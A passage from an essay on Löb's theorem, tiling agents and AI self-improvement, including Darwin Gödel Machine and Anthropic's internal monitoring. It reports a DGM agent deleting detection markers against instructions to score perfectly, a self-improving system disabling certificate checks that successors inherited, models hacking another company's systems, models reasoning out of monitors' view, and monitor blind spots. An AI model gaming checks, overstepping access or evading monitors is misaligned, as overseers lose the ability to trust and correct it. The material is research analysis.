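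Steinhardt answered that it depends on the guarantee. With far fewer than 10^100 samples, he said, he could be that confident that two averages differ by at most 0.01, provided the samples were not too dependent on one another. This is correct, since about 1.2 million independent trials are enough to estimate the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with less than a 10^-100 chance of being wrong. But the estimate is rather coarse. If a routine scores 0 when the valley floods and 1 otherwise, an average within 0.01 of perfect still allows one flood in every 200 runs.

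His other, better reply was that nobody can prove anything about a problem with no structure either. If a problem has enough structure for strong proofs, it would be unimaginative to assume that statistics could not use it too.

Researchers have since taken up this idea for trained AI systems. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes work at the Alignment Research Center on catastrophic failures too rare for random sampling to find. He thinks methods that examine a model's internal workings are more promising than methods that only observe its outputs. In one of his examples, a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of ordinary trials before then would reveal the problem, but examining the model's internal workings might. The example also supports Yudkowsky's worry about context, since a failure that almost never occurs in testing may become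 common when conditions change.

Yudkowsky ended by saying that he would accept a per-step failure probability of 10^-100 from any statistical technique whose assumptions were true, but he expected the assumptions to be the problem. If there is a one in a million chance that the trials do not represent real conditions, and the routine might well fail if they don't, more trials of the same kind cannot bring the risk much below one in a million. The same limit applies to proof. As another participant remarked, a theorem prover running on current hardware gives a wrong answer far more often than once in 10^100 runs.

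So neither method will achieve 10^-100, but the argument about a billion steps only requires the agent to avoid a billion separate risks. If a billion statistical tests all depend on one assumption, such as that a particular source of random numbers works properly, they share a single risk, just as proofs from the same axioms do. The risks add up if every test needs a new assumption about the conditions the latest routine will meet, or if every proof needs a new axiom about the latest hardware.

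### Proofs about a physical dam

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls logical certainty an illusion. He rejects the hope that proof will make an AI's conduct more certain than statistics could. Unlike a proof in pure mathematics, a proof that the valley will stay dry depends on observation. Even to work out how its past actions and observations are related, an agent must assume that its memory is intact. To predict future observations from past ones, it must also start with some assumption about how probable different worlds are. Hibbard regards these starting probabilities as arbitrary and concludes that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

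Hibbard adds that the laws of physics are not settled, so an agent may lack even the right mathematical language for describing its surroundings. Its own internal states are physical too, and it cannot be absolutely certain of them. He recommends estimating the chance of failure and reducing it, instead of seeking proof. In his design, one system observes the world and builds a model of it, and the designers let a second system act only when the estimated errors are small enough. He would test even a design that came with a proof, as chip makers do with processors.

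The objection defeats any claim to certainty, but Yudkowsky had said only that theorems are as strong as their axioms. Over a long series of changes, some of Hibbard's doubts recur and others do not. A mistaken law of physics in T is a single error that affects every proof. It may be disastrous, but its probability does not grow with the number of proofs, whereas the agent runs a new risk of corrupted memory each time it checks something.

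Engineers can make some recurring risks very small without trusting anyone's reasoning. Suppose three computers check every proof and the majority decides. If each makes an undetected error once in a million checks, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. Over a billion checks, the chance of even one wrong decision is about 0.3 per cent. Yudkowsky described a similar design in which individual transistors rarely fail and the designer proves that the program still works if any one instruction goes wrong. Neither method helps with a design flaw that all the copies have.

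A wrong specification is a different kind of error. Suppose the engineer defined the goal G by the reading on a water gauge instead of the water itself. A successor could then satisfy G by interfering with the gauge, and each program in the line would correctly prove that its replacement preserved G. The proofs would keep the mistake from growing, but they would also preserve it. And if a successor adopts a new model of the world, someone or something must restate G in the new terms. T cannot prove that the new wording captures what the engineer wanted, since the engineer's intention is not among its axioms. Each restatement therefore adds a new risk of error in the part of the code for which Yudkowsky most wanted proofs.

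Hibbard separately proposes a way around Löb's theorem. Physics appears to limit the amount of information the universe can hold, so he argues that an agent needs only a theory about a finite, though enormous, collection of objects. In principle, any statement in such a theory can be decided by replacing "for every x" with a list of all the cases. The theory cannot express the usual statement of its own consistency, because that statement refers to infinitely many proofs, and Hibbard has found no version of Gödel's theorems that applies to it. But no computer inside the universe could work through the full list. Hibbard notes that there may be shortcuts, but to approve a builder, the parent would need one that covered all the builder's later proofs together.

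### Why a billion?

How reliable each risky change must be depends on how many the AI needs to make. If it needs only a thousand, a failure rate of one in 100,000 per change gives it a 99 per cent chance of surviving them all. Sinick asked Yudkowsky why an AI should need billions of self-modifications when people do not.

Someone answered that an AI can change itself more easily than a person can. Another participant pointed out that this shows only that an AI could make billions of changes, not that it has to. Human intelligence exists without them, and it was an open question whether anything more intelligent would require them. A third participant replied that human intelligence did take billions of modifications, through evolution. The first general AI would almost certainly be imperfect, and once it was much more intelligent than its makers, only it could improve itself. It would therefore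 rewrite itself many times, unless human intelligence happened to be close to the best possible or the makers got almost everything right at the first attempt.

This is a fair argument for many changes, but "many" could mean a few hundred. Sinick expected an AI to rebuild one module at a time, in large steps. The reply was that some changes would be large and others small, and that an AI should be able to make a small change without verifying everything again. Most small changes, such as a faster sorting routine, don't carry the risk in question. An agent might make a billion of these, but only a few dozen changes that affect how it judges later ones.

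The arithmetic also treats every failure as final. Fallenstein imagined that each rewrite had some chance of making an AI "wirehead", or tamper with its own reward signal instead of pursuing its task. The human operators might step in every 50,000 rewrites or so and repair it, so a failure would delay the series of rewrites but not end it. Fallenstein worried about what the AI would want by the time it no longer needed the operators.

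### An emulated human who edits himself

In the November 2013 exchange with Steinhardt, Fallenstein used a thought experiment to argue for extreme reliability. Someone makes a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as he does. The emulation tries to become superintelligent while keeping Steinhardt's values, so that it can save the world. It attempts billions of changes to itself, mostly small, and uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe.

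Fallenstein expected that the emulation would either fail or give up on making a billion changes. Failure would mean ending up with very different values or no longer working at all. It would give up if it thought hard about how much confidence each change required and realised that ordinary reasoning could not supply it. Formally verified proofs were the only way Fallenstein knew for a human to become confident enough about most of the changes. A convincing case that the emulation could manage with ordinary reasoning would have moved Fallenstein towards thinking that the obstacle did not matter much in practice.

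Steinhardt did not think this captured their disagreement, which he thought was mainly about the lack of concrete examples. But when Fallenstein asked, he agreed, with some hedges, that the existence of human reasoning made it likely that there is a kind of reasoning closer to ours than to formal logic, to which Löb's theorem does not apply, and which is safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find it. AI researchers were unlikely to arrive at a safe kind of reasoning by accident, Fallenstein argued, unless nearly every kind except the human one was easy to make safe.

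The thought experiment gives good reason to think that unaided human judgement would not be reliable enough for a billion risky edits. It gives less reason to think that Löb's theorem would be an obstacle for an emulation who took Fallenstein's advice. Suppose he makes an edit only after a proof checker accepts a proof, in a fixed theory, that the edit does not change his values. He trusts the theory as mathematicians do. He examines one edit at a time and never has to prove that all the proofs he will accept in future have true conclusions. He would meet the obstacle only if he required such a proof before making an edit that changed how he would judge later edits.

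His other option, stopping early, is also safer than it sounds, because an emulation who declines risky edits keeps his values but improves more slowly. Slower improvement is a serious drawback only if he has to become superintelligent soon, as the story's references to saving the world suggest.

### High confidence with and without general trust

The argument from reliability shows that over a long series of irreversible changes, the agent's risks must be extremely small or largely shared. To bring back the Löbian obstacle, it must also show that the agent can reach this level of safety only through general trust in its own reasoning or its successor's. Otherwise, the agent may not need anything that Löb's theorem rules out.

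The premise is false for some systems. Suppose the reservoir program can replace its search routine any number of times, but a fixed checker must first accept a proof in T that the new routine will keep the water below the rim until the next replacement and will leave the dam in a state from which a safe routine can take over. Each proof covers one routine for one period. If T's axioms are true and the hardware works, the dam survives a billion replacements. The program cannot prove this about the whole series in advance, but the dam's safety does not depend on such a proof, and an engineer who accepts T can see from outside that the series is safe.

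An agent can also have general trust without being reliable. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors gives no bound on how long it takes before the trust holds to within one part in 10^11, or even one part in ten.

Löb's argument does not return as an agent's confidence gets closer to 1. The reflection principle avoids it at 99.999999999 per cent as well as at 99, so an agent can consistently limit its doubt about each present belief to one part in 10^11. Its doubt that a billion such beliefs are all true is then at most 1 per cent, even if the beliefs are not independent. Only a demand for probability exactly 1 would bring the argument back, and Yudkowsky did not make that demand. But the result shows only that the agent can consistently be that confident, not that it has the evidence to justify it.

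The premise is much more plausible when the parent must hand over the judging as well as the work. This is the builder's case, which is hardest when the handover is permanent, nobody can repair the result, and the parent cannot wait. The parent will then no longer be there to check later changes one by one. If its rule requires a proof that the goal itself will be achieved, the original obstacle applies in full.

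Even here, the reliability argument favours proof but not that particular rule. With a rule like that of Payor's Bot₂, a line of any length can fail only if T is unsound or the hardware faults, and T does not become more likely to be unsound with each generation. A designer who wants a billion safe steps therefore doesn't need any program to prove its own theory sound.

Löb's theorem does not stop a parent that relies on probabilities from approving the builder, but the parent needs a reason to think that the builder's errors, and those of every later program, will be extremely rare or will nearly all come from one source that it can examine now. Trials cannot provide this reason, because no trial includes the evidence that later programs will use. A general argument about how those programs reason might provide it, and Fallenstein thought the first AI in a series would need this kind of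 argument. The self-trust theorem is only a start on such an argument.

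## Does it affect deep-learning systems, which do not act on proofs?

The AI systems that now help to build their own successors are neural networks, which act without first proving that their actions are good. A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer changes a little at a time during training until the outputs score well. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and a coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands and edit files. A coding agent has no fixed list of axioms and no rule that it must prove an action good. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't stop it from approving a successor, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to trust the successor.

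### Why the theorem does not apply

The reservoir program got stuck because it had a theory T, a provability predicate □ that meets the derivability conditions, and a rule that it may act only on a proof of its goal. A coding agent has no such rule, and that alone means the obstacle does not apply to it.

A language model also lacks the other two properties, distribution and necessitation. The nearest thing it has to a theorem is a sentence it will agree to, so let Nφ mean "the model outputs yes when asked whether φ is true". Distribution would require a model that outputs yes for φ and for "if φ, then ψ" to output yes for ψ as well. Necessitation would require a model that outputs yes for φ to output yes for Nφ. Training guarantees neither, and the answer can depend on the question's wording. Löb's derivation uses necessitation in its second line, so it fails there. The theorem fails to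 apply to people for the same reason. But if a reasoner's beliefs are too disorderly for the theorem to describe, that gives us no reason to trust it.

An engineer might still want to prove something about a network from outside. Suppose a network labels gate schedules "safe" or "unsafe", and the engineer wants T to prove, for every schedule b, "if the network labels b safe, then b is safe". Löb's theorem does not forbid this, even though the statement resembles the soundness schema, because a label is not a proof in T. The proof is easy for a network that labels everything unsafe. It is hard for a useful network because nobody knows what calculation the weights carry out. Levine notes that even the engineers who design current systems often cannot follow the systems' reasoning except by reading the text produced along the way.

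### What could still carry over

Some limits that come from self-reference hold for any program, including a network. For any network that estimates how likely sentences are to be true, there is a sentence about the network's own estimate that makes that estimate wrong by at least a half. Further training cannot prevent this. And if a theory T is consistent, no network can write a valid proof in T that T is sound.

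These predictions illustrate Christiano's 2013 point that understanding proof and probability helps people predict what powerful networks will do, even if they build those networks by experiment. Both predictions are certain, but neither describes a failure that would worry a dam's owner.

The obstacle could matter more to a network that has to certify its successor. Suppose a company asks a language model to approve a retrained version of itself, which will in turn approve later versions. The company requires a formal proof in T that everything the new version approves will be safe, and the new version will approve whatever it can prove safe in T. The model is then in the same position as the parent that had to approve the builder. The company's demand for a proof creates the obstacle, so it arises even though the model is a neural network.

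If the company accepts a well-argued judgement instead of a proof, Löb's theorem no longer applies. The company must then decide how far to trust the model's judgement of a system that may reason in ways the model cannot follow. The two versions are also likely to share blind spots if they learned from much the same data.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

One way to avoid both proof and opinion is to test each new version. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code and relies on test results where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have needed a proof. They dropped proof for a practical reason unrelated to Löb's theorem. They argue that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, an extra tool for running tests may confuse a coding agent if it was designed for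 a different setup.

The system starts with a single agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each round has four steps.

1. A selection program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have produced few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its code, which becomes the child.
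4. The system tests the child on programming tasks. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems in real Python projects, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every change, progress soon slowed. The agents also improved less when the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line.

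The strongest SWE-bench agents were tested on 200 tasks, so a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be a lucky one. But Zhang and colleagues ran further tests whose results luck cannot easily explain. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0 per cent and the best one scored 59.5 per cent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although that run had never used Polyglot tasks.

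Löb's theorem plays no part here because no agent has to approve its child. A fixed program does that, using the same test for every generation, much as Davis checked every level of Milawa against Level 1. The agents could not alter the selection program or the language model's weights. When a Milawa checker accepts a formula, however, a Level 1 proof of it exists, whereas a good benchmark score shows only that the agent did well on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that are better at programming tasks will also be better at improving themselves, and they acknowledge that benchmarks may leave out properties such as safety.

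### A perfect score for the wrong reason

In a separate experiment, the system tried to fix a fault in the language model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote what looked like the record of a successful test run without running anything. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code insert special markers into its records whenever it used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a record. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding such imitation and using real tools.

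One agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent, by deleting the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The detector then found nothing, although the model could still invent test runs. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that this sort of cheating was more frequent when they left it visible.

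By the loop's own measure, the cheating agent was the best in the archive. Zhang and colleagues discovered the cheating by examining what the agent had changed. A goal defined by the reading on a water gauge could mislead successive proof-based agents in a similar way.

Later agents can also inherit a fault that no test covers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite both the agent that does the work and its own procedure for making improvements. Some of the benchmark tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which normal checks reject, so the system added a standing instruction to skip those checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks they had not seen before, even after further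 rounds on a clean benchmark.

So a fault that one agent learns can persist through its successors even if each is tested, just as a false axiom can persist through a line of provers. More rounds of testing will not remove the fault if the tests do not penalise it.

### How Anthropic checks Claude's work on new models

At AI companies, AI systems help build new models and the programs around them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely on more than 90 per cent of the work. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured, so it does not yet choose and release its own successor.

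Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work is risky. The index measures who does the work, not whether the work is safe to rely on.

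Anthropic's monitoring figures are more directly relevant to trust. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed for August, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of those transcripts reached a person.

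The block rate doesn't count harmful actions that the monitor let through, so it is not a failure rate. If one decision in a million were harmful and the monitor missed a tenth of those, about 100 harmful decisions in a billion would get past it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a million of the permitted decisions were harmful, reviewers would have to examine a random sample of about 3 million and find none harmful. The 50 cases a week that people see are a poor substitute for a random sample, because the system selects cases that look serious. Levine adds that monitoring often depends on reading a model's written reasoning, and that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing it down.

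Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access similar to its employees'. Ghaffary also reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The pause suggests that earlier checks had missed something important, but also that people could still stop the training.

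This is close to how a chief operator trusts a deputy. It can justify letting an AI do a lot of supervised work when people can undo the results, but it falls far short of showing that failures are as rare as a billion irreversible changes could require. The evidence also comes from a period when people made the final decisions, so it is weaker evidence about systems that make those decisions themselves.

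### Networks that write proofs for a fixed checker

Proof now has another role in AI, as a way to check a network's output. Mathematicians use AI systems to find proofs, and the results often include a version that a computer can check. The network can search by any method, and nobody has to trust it, because a small, conventional program verifies each line and rejects any proof that contains a mistake.

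An engineer could run the reservoir on this plan, with a network as the child and permanent code that runs a schedule b only if it comes with a proof of φ_b. The engineer can then replace the network with a stronger one as often as necessary, without knowing the new network's goals. The network never has to prove that T is sound, so the plan requires no self-trust. Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI" hope to extend this kind of assurance from mathematics to systems that act in the world.

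The plan moves the risk to the statement that the checker verifies. Levine's example is a tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician wanted. For the dam, φ_b might assume that the gates never jam. A network that searches hard for provable schedules may find one that works only under that assumption, just as the agent with the perfect score found the gap in its test. A better network would find such gaps more easily, so it helps to have people re-examine the model of the dam whenever they install a new network.

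The system needs self-trust only if it may also replace the checker with a program that will judge later systems by proofs in T, and must first prove that all those later systems will be safe. It is then in the same position as the builder, no matter how the network finds its proofs.

Löb's theorem can also help programs that act on proofs. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. FairBot reads the other player's code and cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let φ be "both cooperate". Peano arithmetic (PA) can verify from their code that if φ has a proof, each will find a proof that the other will cooperate, and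 so will cooperate itself. So PA proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

The FairBots use only one instance of the soundness schema, so they do not need general trust. PA can prove that instance because the programs respond to the proof. Duclaux and colleagues have checked results of this kind in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable mathematics, and built software that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. A language model's weights are poorly suited to such proofs, but two language models could each submit a short program like FairBot to act on their behalf.

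### A verified theorem about an agent that proves nothing

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, use Lean for a different purpose. Their "reflective" agents are language models with fixed weights that learn by recording lessons from past tasks and reusing them. The theorem concerns regret, which is the agent's expected total loss over T tasks (T is a number here, not a theory) minus the loss of the best procedure in some comparison class:

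R_T = J_T(agent) − inf J_T(μ).

Here J_T is the expected total loss, each task contributes between 0 and 1, and inf is the lowest loss that procedures μ in the class achieve or approach. Each procedure's loss includes the effects of its own earlier actions, so the comparison accounts for changes the agent makes to its surroundings.

Li and colleagues bound the regret by a sum of terms, including one for useful policies the agent has not yet created, one for bad choices among the policies it has, and one for differences between the idealised procedure and the software that actually runs. If every term grows more slowly than T, any average disadvantage per task shrinks to zero. But if, for example, the agent can keep to one policy for at most a fixed number of tasks, and each fresh start may add a fixed amount to the regret, the bound on the average does not shrink to zero.

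Lean has verified all thirteen numbered results, which gives strong assurance that the conclusions follow from the conditions, but it cannot show that a particular agent meets those conditions. Li and colleagues reason about the agent from outside, so the agent does not have to prove anything about itself or its later versions. The theorem therefore does not require the agent to trust its own reasoning, and the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

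It also protects less than the word "guarantee" may suggest. If an agent floods the valley 1,000 times in a million tasks, those floods add only 0.001 to its average loss. If the number of floods grows with the square root of the number of tasks, their average contribution still goes to zero. And if every procedure in the comparison class floods the valley just as often, the agent has no regret.

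### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

The obstacle would stop a proof-based agent from approving an equal even if it wanted to. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an AI might not want to create a more capable successor, because the successor could have different goals and defeat it. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would behave. People face the same risk when they build an AI more capable than themselves.

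Suppose developers train an AI to make paper clips. Training rewards the AI whenever it bends metal into the right shape, so it may end up with the goal of bending metal. The AI then trains a better successor with the same reward. The successor might find that casting clips is faster and end up with the goal of casting them. It would make more paper clips, but it would compete with the first AI for metal. The first AI cannot prevent this by copying its own goal into the successor, because the goal is somewhere in its weights, which it can read no better than its developers can.

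Exact copies would avoid the change of goal, but if the goal is "the metal that I bend", each copy competes with the original. Salib accepts that faster hardware is less risky, but he thinks a great increase in speed might still alter an AI's priorities.

He expects an AI to acquire three abilities in this order: recognising this danger, improving itself, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. His reasons are that recognising the danger takes only part of the understanding needed for self-improvement, and that building a capable AI with the right goals is harder than building a capable AI. An AI at about the human level would therefore hold off on improving itself until it had worked out how to make a successor share its goals. Salib predicts a plateau in progress at that point, "at least if AIs have their way".

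But an AI that recognises the danger of building a successor might still build one. Suppose it expects to bend 1,000 clips if it stays as it is, and a successor would bend a million if it had the same goal and none otherwise. An AI that maximises its expected number of bent clips should build the successor if the chance that it has the same goal is above one in 1,000. Waiting until it can solve the problem would be better still, but it may not have time. Salib himself points out that developers tend to shut down old models once they have better ones, which gives an AI less to lose by taking the risk.

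Self-improvement may also not require the awareness Salib describes. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its scores by rewriting its code, and its agents did not need to consider whether their successors' goals might differ from their own. Salib would probably not count this, because he limits his claim to systems that act on a model of their own goals and sets aside tools that people use to improve AI. His position is consistent, but it leaves out much of the current work, and he agrees that such tools could be a serious danger.

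Another objection is that AIs might build successors because they expect their rivals to do so. Salib replies that AIs could coordinate better than people can, by showing one another their code or by relying on being copies, and that there may be very few of them at first. Anthropic's 30,000 agents make that second point seem less likely, although many may be copies of the same model. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose to 26 per cent within six months, so any reluctance such systems might have did not prevent that rise. This does not refute Salib's prediction, since people direct the work and Claude may not have the kind of goals he has in mind.

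Salib's main worry and the Löbian obstacle are separate problems, and an AI could face either one without the other. If Löb's theorem were false and the paper-clip AI could prove its own reasoning sound, it would still not know whether its successor's goal was bending or casting. If it could instead read and copy goals perfectly, that would answer Salib's main worry, but an agent that acted only on proofs would still be unable to approve an equal successor. This is the case with the reservoir's child, which has exactly the same goal as its parent.

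### The tiling work in recent research on self-improvement

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Schmidhuber, describes the Gödel machine as the "theoretical ceiling" of self-improvement. It organises current work by what a system changes and where it gets its feedback. Changes to a model's weights are slower and more lasting, while changes to the prompts, memory and tools around it are faster and easier to reverse. The survey also describes the success-story algorithm, a 1990s method that undoes a system's changes to itself when they do not lead to a lasting acceleration in reward. This method relies on being able to undo changes, whereas the Gödel machine needs a proof before it makes them.

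Pu and colleagues come closer to the tiling problem, though they don't use its logic. They define recursive self-improvement as a system revising both its built-in preferences for some solutions over others and the procedure that updates those preferences. They argue that once the procedure changes, people must reassess the tests and safeguards for all later updates. This is a practical version of the builder's case. The studies they selected evaluated revised procedures more for gains in ability than for whether safety constraints survived and people could still intervene, so there is least evidence on the question the tiling work was meant to address.

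*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, is about future language models that keep learning after their release. In one sentence it recommends theoretical work on whether an agent's values stay stable, and lists MIRI's research on tiling agents and logical induction among earlier attempts. Most of its other proposals are practical. It mainly recommends that such models store what they learn as text that people can read and edit, and that people be able to reverse an update.

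One of the proposed experiments resembles a test for tiling. Researchers would give a model a written set of principles and invite it to revise them, then give the revised version to a fresh copy of the model, repeating this until a copy consistently declines to change anything. They could also train the model on its own decisions to see whether its values stabilize. A set of principles that survives this process is stable in roughly the sense that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, but only for the models and number of rounds tested. It may also differ from the original set.
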